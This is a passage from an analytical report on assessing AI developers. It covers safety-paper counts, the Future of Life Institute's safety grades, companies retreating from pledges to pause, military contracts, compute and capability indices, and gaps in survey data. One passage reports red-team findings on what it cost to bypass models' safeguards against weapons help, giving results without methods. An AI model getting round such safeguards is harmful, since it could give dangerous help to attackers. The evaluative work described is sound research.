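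Counting the 80 papers from the three leading companies by area is more informative than giving a single total. The largest group, 31 papers on human feedback, includes the technique that made chatbots much more helpful, and Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Excluding the whole group, which would leave 49 papers, would be too strict because it also includes work on supervising systems more capable than people. By contrast, the companies published only three papers on power-seeking, an area where precautions could make a product less useful.

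Ren and colleagues also argue that people tend, out of habit, to accept work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, even if the same work by other authors would look like ordinary capability research. Public relations and the search for grants add to the problem. A coder who classifies papers by author will reproduce this bias, so it is better to read at least the abstract.

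### Papers and practice

Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep some safety work private because publishing can help competitors or foreign governments, and because writing a paper takes effort. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because it could show attackers how to get round a defence. To allow for unpublished work, they also considered how far reputation, regulation and commercial usefulness would push companies towards each area. They expected companies to continue neglecting research on interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and small demonstrations of misbehaviour for testing safety methods.

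Secrecy can also distort trends. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published research on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If so, a fall in its safety papers would not mean it was doing less safety research.

A company may publish a method without using it. A paper may describe an experiment on a small model that never reaches a product. Companies also use methods they seldom write about. Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation as widely deployed but found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their data. They also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a particular model, although these are often better evidence of practice than a research paper. A coder studying a company's practice should record papers and system cards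 separately. Even a company with plenty of both can have serious accidents.

### What a zero can show

Most of these objections concern how much safety work a developer does and how good it is, so they matter less for finding developers that show none. A company with no safety papers, safety staff, safety framework or web page on the subject looks inactive under both Delaney's narrow definition and Strauss's broad one. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that some projects with no identifiable safety engagement were fairly large and well funded. These projects may be working on safety in private, but a regulator would have good reason to ask them about it first.

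A count of zero safety papers needs checking before anyone acts on it. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, one of the most cited publishers of safety research, so a search of that database alone would have given Anthropic a count of zero. Strauss and colleagues avoided this mistake by also collecting papers from Anthropic's website.

A project with no visible safety activity can easily change its classification. It can publish a page about ethics in an afternoon, and under the 2020 codebook even a sentence acknowledging the dangers could move it from unspecified to moderate. If regulators or investors began to reward projects for showing some activity, the number showing none would probably fall quickly, with little change in how anyone built AGI.

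## Grading companies' safety practices with expert panels

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence about leading AI companies and asks a panel of experts to grade their safety practices. A hastily written page about ethics can change how the 2020 survey codes a project, but it is unlikely to impress a specialist who knows what serious safety work looks like. The Summer 2026 edition of the index, the fourth since December 2024, covers nine companies.

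### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute starts by choosing indicators, which are the facts that reviewers will look at for every company. There were 37 in Summer 2026, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): the tests for dangerous capabilities that a company has run on its flagship models.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
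- Safety Frameworks (4): how the company's published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

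The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including research papers, company policies and press reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about practices that firms seldom disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The staff then set out the evidence in grading sheets, with the companies side by side. One row of the Safety Frameworks sheet shows how each company defines the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one document and reserves a separate document for more extreme dangers. Four companies have no framework of their own, so their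 columns list joint commitments they have signed.

Seven reviewers graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute asked them to apply absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another, and let them decide how much each indicator mattered within a domain. It converts letters to numbers on the American scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus moves the number by about a third of a point. The average of the reviewers' grades gives a domain score d, and the overall score is

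overall = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6.

Because the domains count equally, an indicator tends to carry more weight in a domain that has fewer of them. An Existential Safety indicator makes up 1/24 of the total on average, and an Information Sharing indicator makes up 1/60.

The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down when converting them to letter grades. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic's score of 2.67 for risk assessment received a C+, although it was 0.03 short of a B-. The published 2026 scores are all consistent with the same rule.

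### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
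| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain by a wide margin. Its nine letter grades average 0.4, against 1.6 for Information Sharing. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability research because "detection is not prevention".

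Companies did better at writing safety policies than at putting them into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published whistleblower policies, whereas a year earlier only OpenAI had. But reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not followed their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In their safety frameworks, companies may state how many deaths would count as a catastrophe, but they rarely say which test results would require them to add safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can also override its Safety Advisory Group.

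### The retreat from pledges to pause

All six companies in the first edition had signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risks. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind dropped the pause commitments that were in earlier versions of its framework.

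The institute dates OpenAI's current framework to April 2025, before the second edition of the index, so the switch to it can't explain any difference among the last three sets of grades.

A reasonable argument for conditional pledges is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. The reviewers reply that when every company's caution depends on its competitors, the result is a race to the bottom. Both points can be true, but a conditional pledge doesn't slow a company as long as one serious competitor carries on.

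The companies' newer calls for restraint have the same limitation. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. These proposals all require several companies in several countries to stop together on verifiable terms, and they do not specify what would trigger or end a pause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". The evidence in the index supports the weaker claim that they have kept the option of doing so.

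The reviewers also compared companies' public statements with their lobbying. They contrasted Hassabis's public statements about safety with Google's record on policy, which they called "largely uncooperative". OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 53, and reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. Elon Musk personally supported an earlier California bill, but his company xAI was silent on most policy questions. The panel concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. This is also a reason for caution about the 2020 survey, which had little other evidence for many projects.

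### What the four editions can show together

Six companies appear in every edition, but the indicators and the panel have changed each time.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 0.62 |
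| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The average for these six rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The first increase is the hardest to interpret because the Future of Life Institute later dropped two of the indicators it used in 2024, carbon offsets and mission statements. In 2024, it also lowered a company's transparency score by one grade step for not engaging with the survey. OpenAI declined to take part that year, but the penalty explains little of its later rise of 0.78, because one grade step in one domain changes the overall score by only about 0.05.

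The last two editions are the easiest to compare. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Six of the eight reviewers stayed, and one new reviewer joined. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

The two new indicators probably don't explain the lower grades. Both record things likely to count against a company, but they belong to Current Harms, where grades rose for four of the eight companies and fell for only two. The biggest change was in Risk Assessment, where six companies' grades fell although the indicators were the same. Alibaba and DeepSeek both went from a D to an F. Reviewers found almost nothing to assess at either company in 2026, but the institute had already urged both in the winter to publish basic model evaluations. A stricter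 panel therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as worse practice.

DeepSeek's overall score shows the same problem over a longer period, rising from 0.37 to 1.02 and then falling to 0.47 within a year. The company may have changed somewhat, but such large swings in both directions suggest that reviewers have trouble grading a company that publishes so little.

Letter grades can also make small changes in score look larger. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03 points. The institute's 2026 report grades OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in one passage and a C in the scorecard, and only the C fits the institute's usual rounding.

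### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Giving the six domains equal weight is a choice, and someone who worries mainly about extinction might choose differently. The published letters allow a partial test. Multiply the value g of a company's letter in each domain by any positive weight w:

weighted score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₆g₆.

The top three companies and the bottom one would keep their places under any positive weighting of the domain grades. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain and higher in at least one, so its weighted score is always higher. The same is true of OpenAI compared with Google DeepMind, which has a higher grade than each of the remaining six companies in every domain. Mistral is last or joint last in every domain.

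Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead there, a difference the letter grades don't show. A large enough weight on that domain would therefore put OpenAI first. If scores are rounded down to letters, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4. Across all six domains, Anthropic's scores add up to about 2.3 points more than OpenAI's (6 × 0.38). For OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, Risk Assessment would have to count at least nearly seven times as much as each other domain (1 + 2.3/0.4).

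The order lower in the ranking is much less secure. Z.ai scores 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87, yet Alibaba's letter grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain. Any positive weighting of the letter grades would reverse that order, so Z.ai's lead must come from fractions lost in rounding. xAI's position depends on the weights. Without Current Harms, its letter grades add up to 2.7, against 2.4 for Alibaba and 1.7 for Z.ai, and it would move from seventh place to fifth.

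This test can't check the weights that reviewers choose within each domain, because nobody outside the panel knows them. No reweighting would correct a bias that affects all six domains.

### Objections to the grades

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, has strong views about the companies it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its leader, Max Tegmark, responded to the Summer 2025 results by calling binding safety standards "the only solution". The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. Those criteria may rule out financial bias, but they don't stop the institute from choosing people who agree with it.

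A panel of pessimists would probably give every company lower grades, particularly on Existential Safety, but it is less clear why it would favour Anthropic over Mistral. Removing that domain does not change the order of the companies, as calculated from their letter grades. The ranking of the leaders is therefore easier to defend than the top company's grade of C+.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid. As a result, outsiders can't see whether seven reviewers roughly agreed on a C or split between As and Fs. They also can't tell which gaps between companies reflect real differences. If one of four reviewers in a domain raised a company's grade by 0.3, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 / (4 × 6) = 0.0125, which is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. Publishing the range of grades for each domain, without names, would fix much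 of this with little loss of candour.

Companies can also score higher by disclosing more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important precautions, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. One of the Information Sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered in 2026 ranked in the top five.

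Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had ignored the winter survey but answered the summer one, while xAI answered only the winter one. Meta's largest gain was in Information Sharing. Participation was only part of the reason for these changes, because Meta had also published a fuller safety framework and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had generated sexual images of minors.

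Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can't prevent this on someone else's computer. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Mistral had neither. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also release weights, scored higher than Mistral.

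Grades are harder to compare across countries. In Summer 2025, the institute warned that it was grading Chinese companies on self-governance and disclosure, which are less prominent in China's corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, while the United States and Britain had no comparable law. Its grading sheets now explain Chinese law for each domain. Generative AI providers in China must assess security before launch, register their algorithms and label AI-generated content. Fines for some violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

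This context helps with some domains more than others. The institute finds that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so complying with Chinese law does not fill the gap in Risk Assessment. Compliance does count for content labelling, where a reviewer has to decide whether a company deserves credit for obeying a law. A reviewer concerned with danger to the public should give credit, because a label works equally well whether or not the company wanted to add it, but one trying to predict what the company would do without the law should give less. The institute's reviewers leaned towards the second view, describing deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" when the danger is existential.

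### Testing the models instead

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises businesses to treat the grades as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, not as a certificate that a model is safe to use. Several groups now test the models directly.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably bypass the safeguards of four AI models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a bypass as reliable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. FAR.AI found no reliable bypass for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for less than $300, and Grok's failed in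 every area for $58.

Anthropic and OpenAI come out ahead in both exercises, but Google's position differs greatly between the two. In the Safety Index, Google DeepMind is close behind OpenAI, with the same letter grades for Risk Assessment and Current Harms. On FAR.AI's measure, Google's model cost less than a forty-fifth as much to defeat as OpenAI's, a result comparable to xAI's. The institute had stopped collecting evidence before FAR.AI published its results, so the Index's reviewers could not have considered them. FAR.AI also used a limited set of attacks and warns that surviving them doesn't prove a model secure.

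OpenAI also did better than Google in later tests, though both did well in absolute terms. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. For models added in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Alibaba does better in some model tests than its overall grade in the Safety Index would suggest. One of its Qwen models scored 81.13 in July on the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, published by the security company F5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.47. Yet OpenAI's overall score in the Index is more than twice Alibaba's, partly because Alibaba loses points for having no safety framework, which a test of its model would not detect. Reviewers had called Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected", and its best domain was Current Harms, which includes those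 results.

Artificial Analysis launched its own safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. The company limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

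It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weights models without the separate filters that a business might add. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. The results are less informative about a bank that runs an open model behind good filters, the kind of customer Mistral has in mind. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst in a separate tracker of how AI agents behave.

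All these tests are easier to repeat than a panel's judgment, and a company can't improve its results by writing a better policy. But testers need access to a model before they can start, and some of the danger comes earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing finished only after its staff had been using a model widely for a while. If a model did something harmful inside the company during that period, a good score after release would come too late to prevent it.

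## Institution, country, military ties and size

A regulator needs legal power over an organization to stop it from deploying a dangerous model. That power depends largely on the type of institution and the country where it operates, so Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded both for each project. They also recorded military connections, which might show whether states are competing to build AGI, and size, as a rough guide to which projects could succeed.

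### Institution

In 2020, 39 of the 72 projects were based at least partly in private corporations and 15 in academic institutions. Seven had no institution, six were in nonprofits, six in publicly traded corporations, and three in government bodies. These counts add up to 76 because four projects had two institution types.

Seven projects have no institution, and most of them appear to consist of one person with a GitHub page. Neither university review boards nor securities regulators have authority over any of the seven.

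Between 2017 and 2020, the number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15, while the number in private corporations rose from 32 to 39. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work. They suggest that companies may have begun to earn short-term profits from long-term AGI research, which would affect how willing those companies were to accept regulation. A general boom in AI could also explain the rise in corporate projects.

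Classifying projects by institution understates the role of governments. Only two projects were based wholly in a government body, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but public money also supported Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, Baidu, Cyc and Soar.

### Country

The coders assigned each project a lead country, where its leadership works, and any partner countries. The United States led 32 projects, China five and Britain four. Two projects gave no location. The projects had leaders in 23 countries and some presence in 37.

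The total of 37 countries depends heavily on what counts as a partner. Six of them (Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) are on the list only because of the Human Brain Project, so leaving out that consortium would cut the total to 31. Blue Brain lost all four of its partner countries between the surveys because the web page naming its partners had gone offline. Counting co-authors as partners would have added Mexico, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

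Lead countries are more reliable, but a project's lead country may not be the only one that can regulate it. DeepMind's lead country is Britain, although its lead institution is Google. British law applies to its London laboratory, but the United States can also act through the parent company.

Fitzgerald and colleagues' suggestion that the United States and China were cooperating more than competing is more doubtful. They inferred this because six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence also had an American one. But the survey's codebook counts a country as a partner even if the company only has a satellite office there. Baidu had an office in California, Tencent had one in Seattle, and the American company AIBrain had one in Shenzhen. A company may open a foreign office to hire people away from its competitors, so at least half of the six cases are poor evidence that the two countries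 were working together.

### Military connections in 2020

The coders marked a project "yes" if it had any identifiable military connection, and "no" only if they found a statement that it did not work with militaries. They marked nine projects "yes", two "no" (AERA and the Human Brain Project), and the other 61 "unspecified".

Seven of the nine projects were American: ACT-R, CLARION, Cyc, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma and Soar. Most had received basic research funding from bodies such as the US Office of Naval Research. Cyc and Soar had more practical ties, since Cyc's owner had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism and Soar's spin-off company advertised military applications. The other two were the projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

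The coders did not treat past military connections consistently. They marked LIDA "yes" because of a past project that the US Navy used to assign jobs. The Robot Brain Project began while its leader was at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons, but they marked it "unspecified" because the connection seemed inactive.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no military was publicly pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They classified the military ties of both OpenAI and DeepMind as unspecified. Google had extensive US defence contracts, but these appeared unrelated to DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

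### From research grants to classified networks

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company quietly deleted the ban, The Intercept (2024) reported. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to MeriTalk. Kelly (2025), a Google vice-president, described Google's contract as an extension of the company's long-standing work with the Pentagon.

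*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed about limits on the use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September, an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said the move to other companies' models was about 90% complete.

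Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the appeals court's ruling a victory for the Pentagon.

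Other companies had begun working with the department by then. On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with seven companies to run AI on its classified networks, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department added Oracle within hours. In August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The table compares the 2020 codes with the later evidence.

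| Developer | Military code in 2020 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | unspecified | 2025 contract; classified networks; GenAI.mil |
| Google (DeepMind) | unspecified | 2025 contract; classified networks; GenAI.mil |
| Microsoft (Microsoft Research AI) | unspecified | classified networks |
| xAI | not yet founded | 2025 contract; classified networks, as part of SpaceX; GenAI.mil |
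| Anthropic | not yet founded | 2025 contract; later excluded as a supply-chain risk |

Under the 2020 rules, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would all get a "yes" for military ties. So would Google and Microsoft if the coders treated each company as a single project. The company that lost its place over limits on weapons and surveillance would therefore get the same code as the companies that replaced it and a professor with a Navy grant for studying memory.

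A more useful codebook would record who pays, what they pay for, whether the system runs on classified networks and which uses the contract forbids. Information on forbidden uses would often be missing. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the Department of Defense had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards.

In 2020 the military mostly paid for research, but now it also buys finished models and pays companies to adapt them. This gives the armed forces a direct interest in which company leads, and it makes the survey's description of military involvement as marginal out of date. It isn't the same as a state trying to build AGI for military dominance, which the survey's military attribute was meant to check for.

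### What open sources cannot show about classified programmes

The July 2025 contracts were announced publicly, but their terms came out only in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Of the contracts in the set, only OpenAI's covered deployment on a classified network. Since even the terms of announced contracts were this hard to get, anyone coding projects for military ties is unlikely to find an unannounced programme.

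Fitzgerald's team searched project websites, the wider web and the acknowledgements in recent papers. They accept that a military with ambitious plans for AGI would probably keep them secret. They also mention µBRAIN and CREATE, two programmes at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that might be early steps towards AGI, although neither is described that way.

Open sources can still provide indirect evidence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". He was arguing for having several suppliers, but the department is unlikely to have depended on Anthropic's model if it had an equally good one of its own in general use. His remark is therefore some evidence against a secret American equivalent in wide use. It is much weaker evidence against a small programme known to few people,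 and it has no bearing on China.

Larger programmes are also harder to hide. Training a leading model from scratch takes large data centres, and outsiders may notice the chips and electricity they use. A military that adapts an existing model using secret data needs far less computing power, so a survey is more likely to miss this work.

### The four large projects of 2020

The codebook classifies projects by full-time staff as small (about five or fewer), small-medium (5 to 15), medium (15 to 30), medium-large (30 to 50) or large (50 or more). Coders could adjust the rating for funding, publications, outside collaborators and progress on AGI. For organisations that also did other work, they considered only the AGI portion. Microsoft Research AI drew on more than 100 researchers but was rated medium-large, because much of their work had little to do with AGI.

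Thirty projects were small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium and two medium-large. The four large ones went on to have very different histories.

| Project | Position in 2020 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | 140 participating institutions, simulating the brain and building tools for neuroscience | ended in 2023 |
| Blue Brain | simulating the mouse brain in Lausanne | ended in 2024 |
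| DeepMind | Google's AGI laboratory in London | merged with Google Brain in 2023 and develops Gemini |
| OpenAI | recently backed by Microsoft | released ChatGPT in 2022 and remains a leading developer |

The two brain projects produced research and tools for neuroscience, but nothing close to AGI. A reader who judged the capacity to build AGI by project size would have ranked them equal to DeepMind and OpenAI.

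Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that a project's size could be misleading, and thought AGI might even come from "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky". Size still matters because a large project can hire more of the available researchers and lobby more effectively.

Headcount was still useful for ruling projects out. None of the 30 small projects has become a leading developer, while two of the four large ones have. Headcount was much less useful for ranking the large projects, because it didn't measure whether their technical approach would work or how much computing power they could get.

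The top band is also too broad now. It groups a laboratory of 60 people with a company of several thousand, so every company in the Future of Life Institute's latest index would presumably count as "large".

### Training compute and spending

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most large language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

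Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 120 times as many as GPT-3.

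This measure would have separated OpenAI from most of the 2020 list, because a project like ACT-R trains nothing on that scale. But developers of closed models often publish neither number. According to one comment in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data is much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Better algorithms also let a developer get more from the same compute. The formula leaves out failed experiments and much of the later training that turns a raw model into a useful product.

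Spending covers more of these costs, but in 2020 it would have been no better a measure than headcount. The European Commission had committed $1 billion to the Human Brain Project over ten years. OpenAI's founders had pledged $1 billion, and Microsoft had invested another $1 billion in 2019. The two projects look broadly similar on these figures, although the Human Brain Project spread its money across 140 institutions and OpenAI spent heavily on training large models.

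Published costs can also cover different things. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Comparing that figure with another company's annual budget would make DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A more direct approach is to measure what a developer's models can do. Any single test eventually stops being useful because models get nearly everything right, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI explains.

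*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Suppose the benchmark has a slope of 0.2. A model 10 points above the difficulty would score about 88%, and one 10 points below would score about 12%. At 30 points above, the score is 99.8%, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish that model from a better one.

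Epoch AI estimates all these values at once from existing results. It can compare two models that have never taken the same test if other models have taken both tests, because those results show which test is harder.

Only the differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model at 174 is therefore 24 points ahead of GPT-5, but it would be wrong to call it 16% more capable.

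*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a top score of 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied with Anthropic's. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's brief five-point lead equaled about four months of progress (5/14 × 12). Leaders this close together are a concern in the race models.

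Epoch AI admits that treating capability as a single number is an oversimplification. A model that excels at mathematics and one that excels at operating software could have the same ECI but would pose different dangers. Coverage is also less complete for smaller models, because Epoch AI prioritizes testing the leading ones.

Unreleased models are a more serious gap for anyone asking who might build AGI first. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a developer's ECI does not reflect these until someone tests them and publishes the results. ECI can therefore make a company that releases quickly look further ahead than it is, and a secretive one further behind. Training compute has the same problem when outsiders do not know that a training run has taken place.

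The ECI also can't replace size throughout a survey, since cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar aren't normally tested on language-model benchmarks. For most small projects, a rough count of staff may be the only measure available. Fitzgerald's team dropped "unspecified" as a size code because they thought coders could always make some judgment. A capability column would need that code again, since a guess about an unreleased model could rank the wrong laboratory first.

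## Missing information, disagreement between coders, and apparent clusters

Coders who mark a project "unspecified" avoid guessing, but anyone totaling the results still has to decide how to count it. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues coded 18 as active on safety and 38, more than half, as unspecified. Depending on what those 38 were doing, the share of projects active on safety could be between 25% and 78%.

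### What silence does to a headline

These two percentages are worst-case bounds. The lower one assumes that none of the unspecified projects was active (18/72), and the upper one that all of them were (56/72). In general, if q is the share of unspecified projects that were active,

share active = (18 + 38q) / 72.

| Assumption about the 38 unspecified projects | q | Share of all projects active |
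|---|---|---|
| none was active | 0% | 25% |
| one in ten was active | 10% | 30% |
| they resembled the 34 projects with a known code | 53% | 53% |
| all were active | 100% | 78% |

The survey's claim that most projects are not active on safety is true if fewer than 18 of the 38 unspecified projects were active. That seems likely, because a team with a safety programme has good reason to mention it, since funders, recruits and customers may ask. But this assumes that teams that don't mention safety work are mostly inactive. If the unspecified projects were active at the same rate as the known ones, a small majority of all projects would be active.

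The stronger claim that most projects neglect safety needs a much stronger assumption. If "neglect" means neither working on safety nor acknowledging the dangers, the coders identified only the four dismissive projects. At least 33 of the 38 unspecified projects would also have to be neglecting safety to make a majority. Fitzgerald's team call their data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect", though they accept that some projects may pay attention to safety without saying so publicly. Their overview chart, however, groups the 38 unspecified projects with the four dismissive ones under "not engaged on safety", so a reader who looks only at the chart sees 42 projects that appear not to care about safety.

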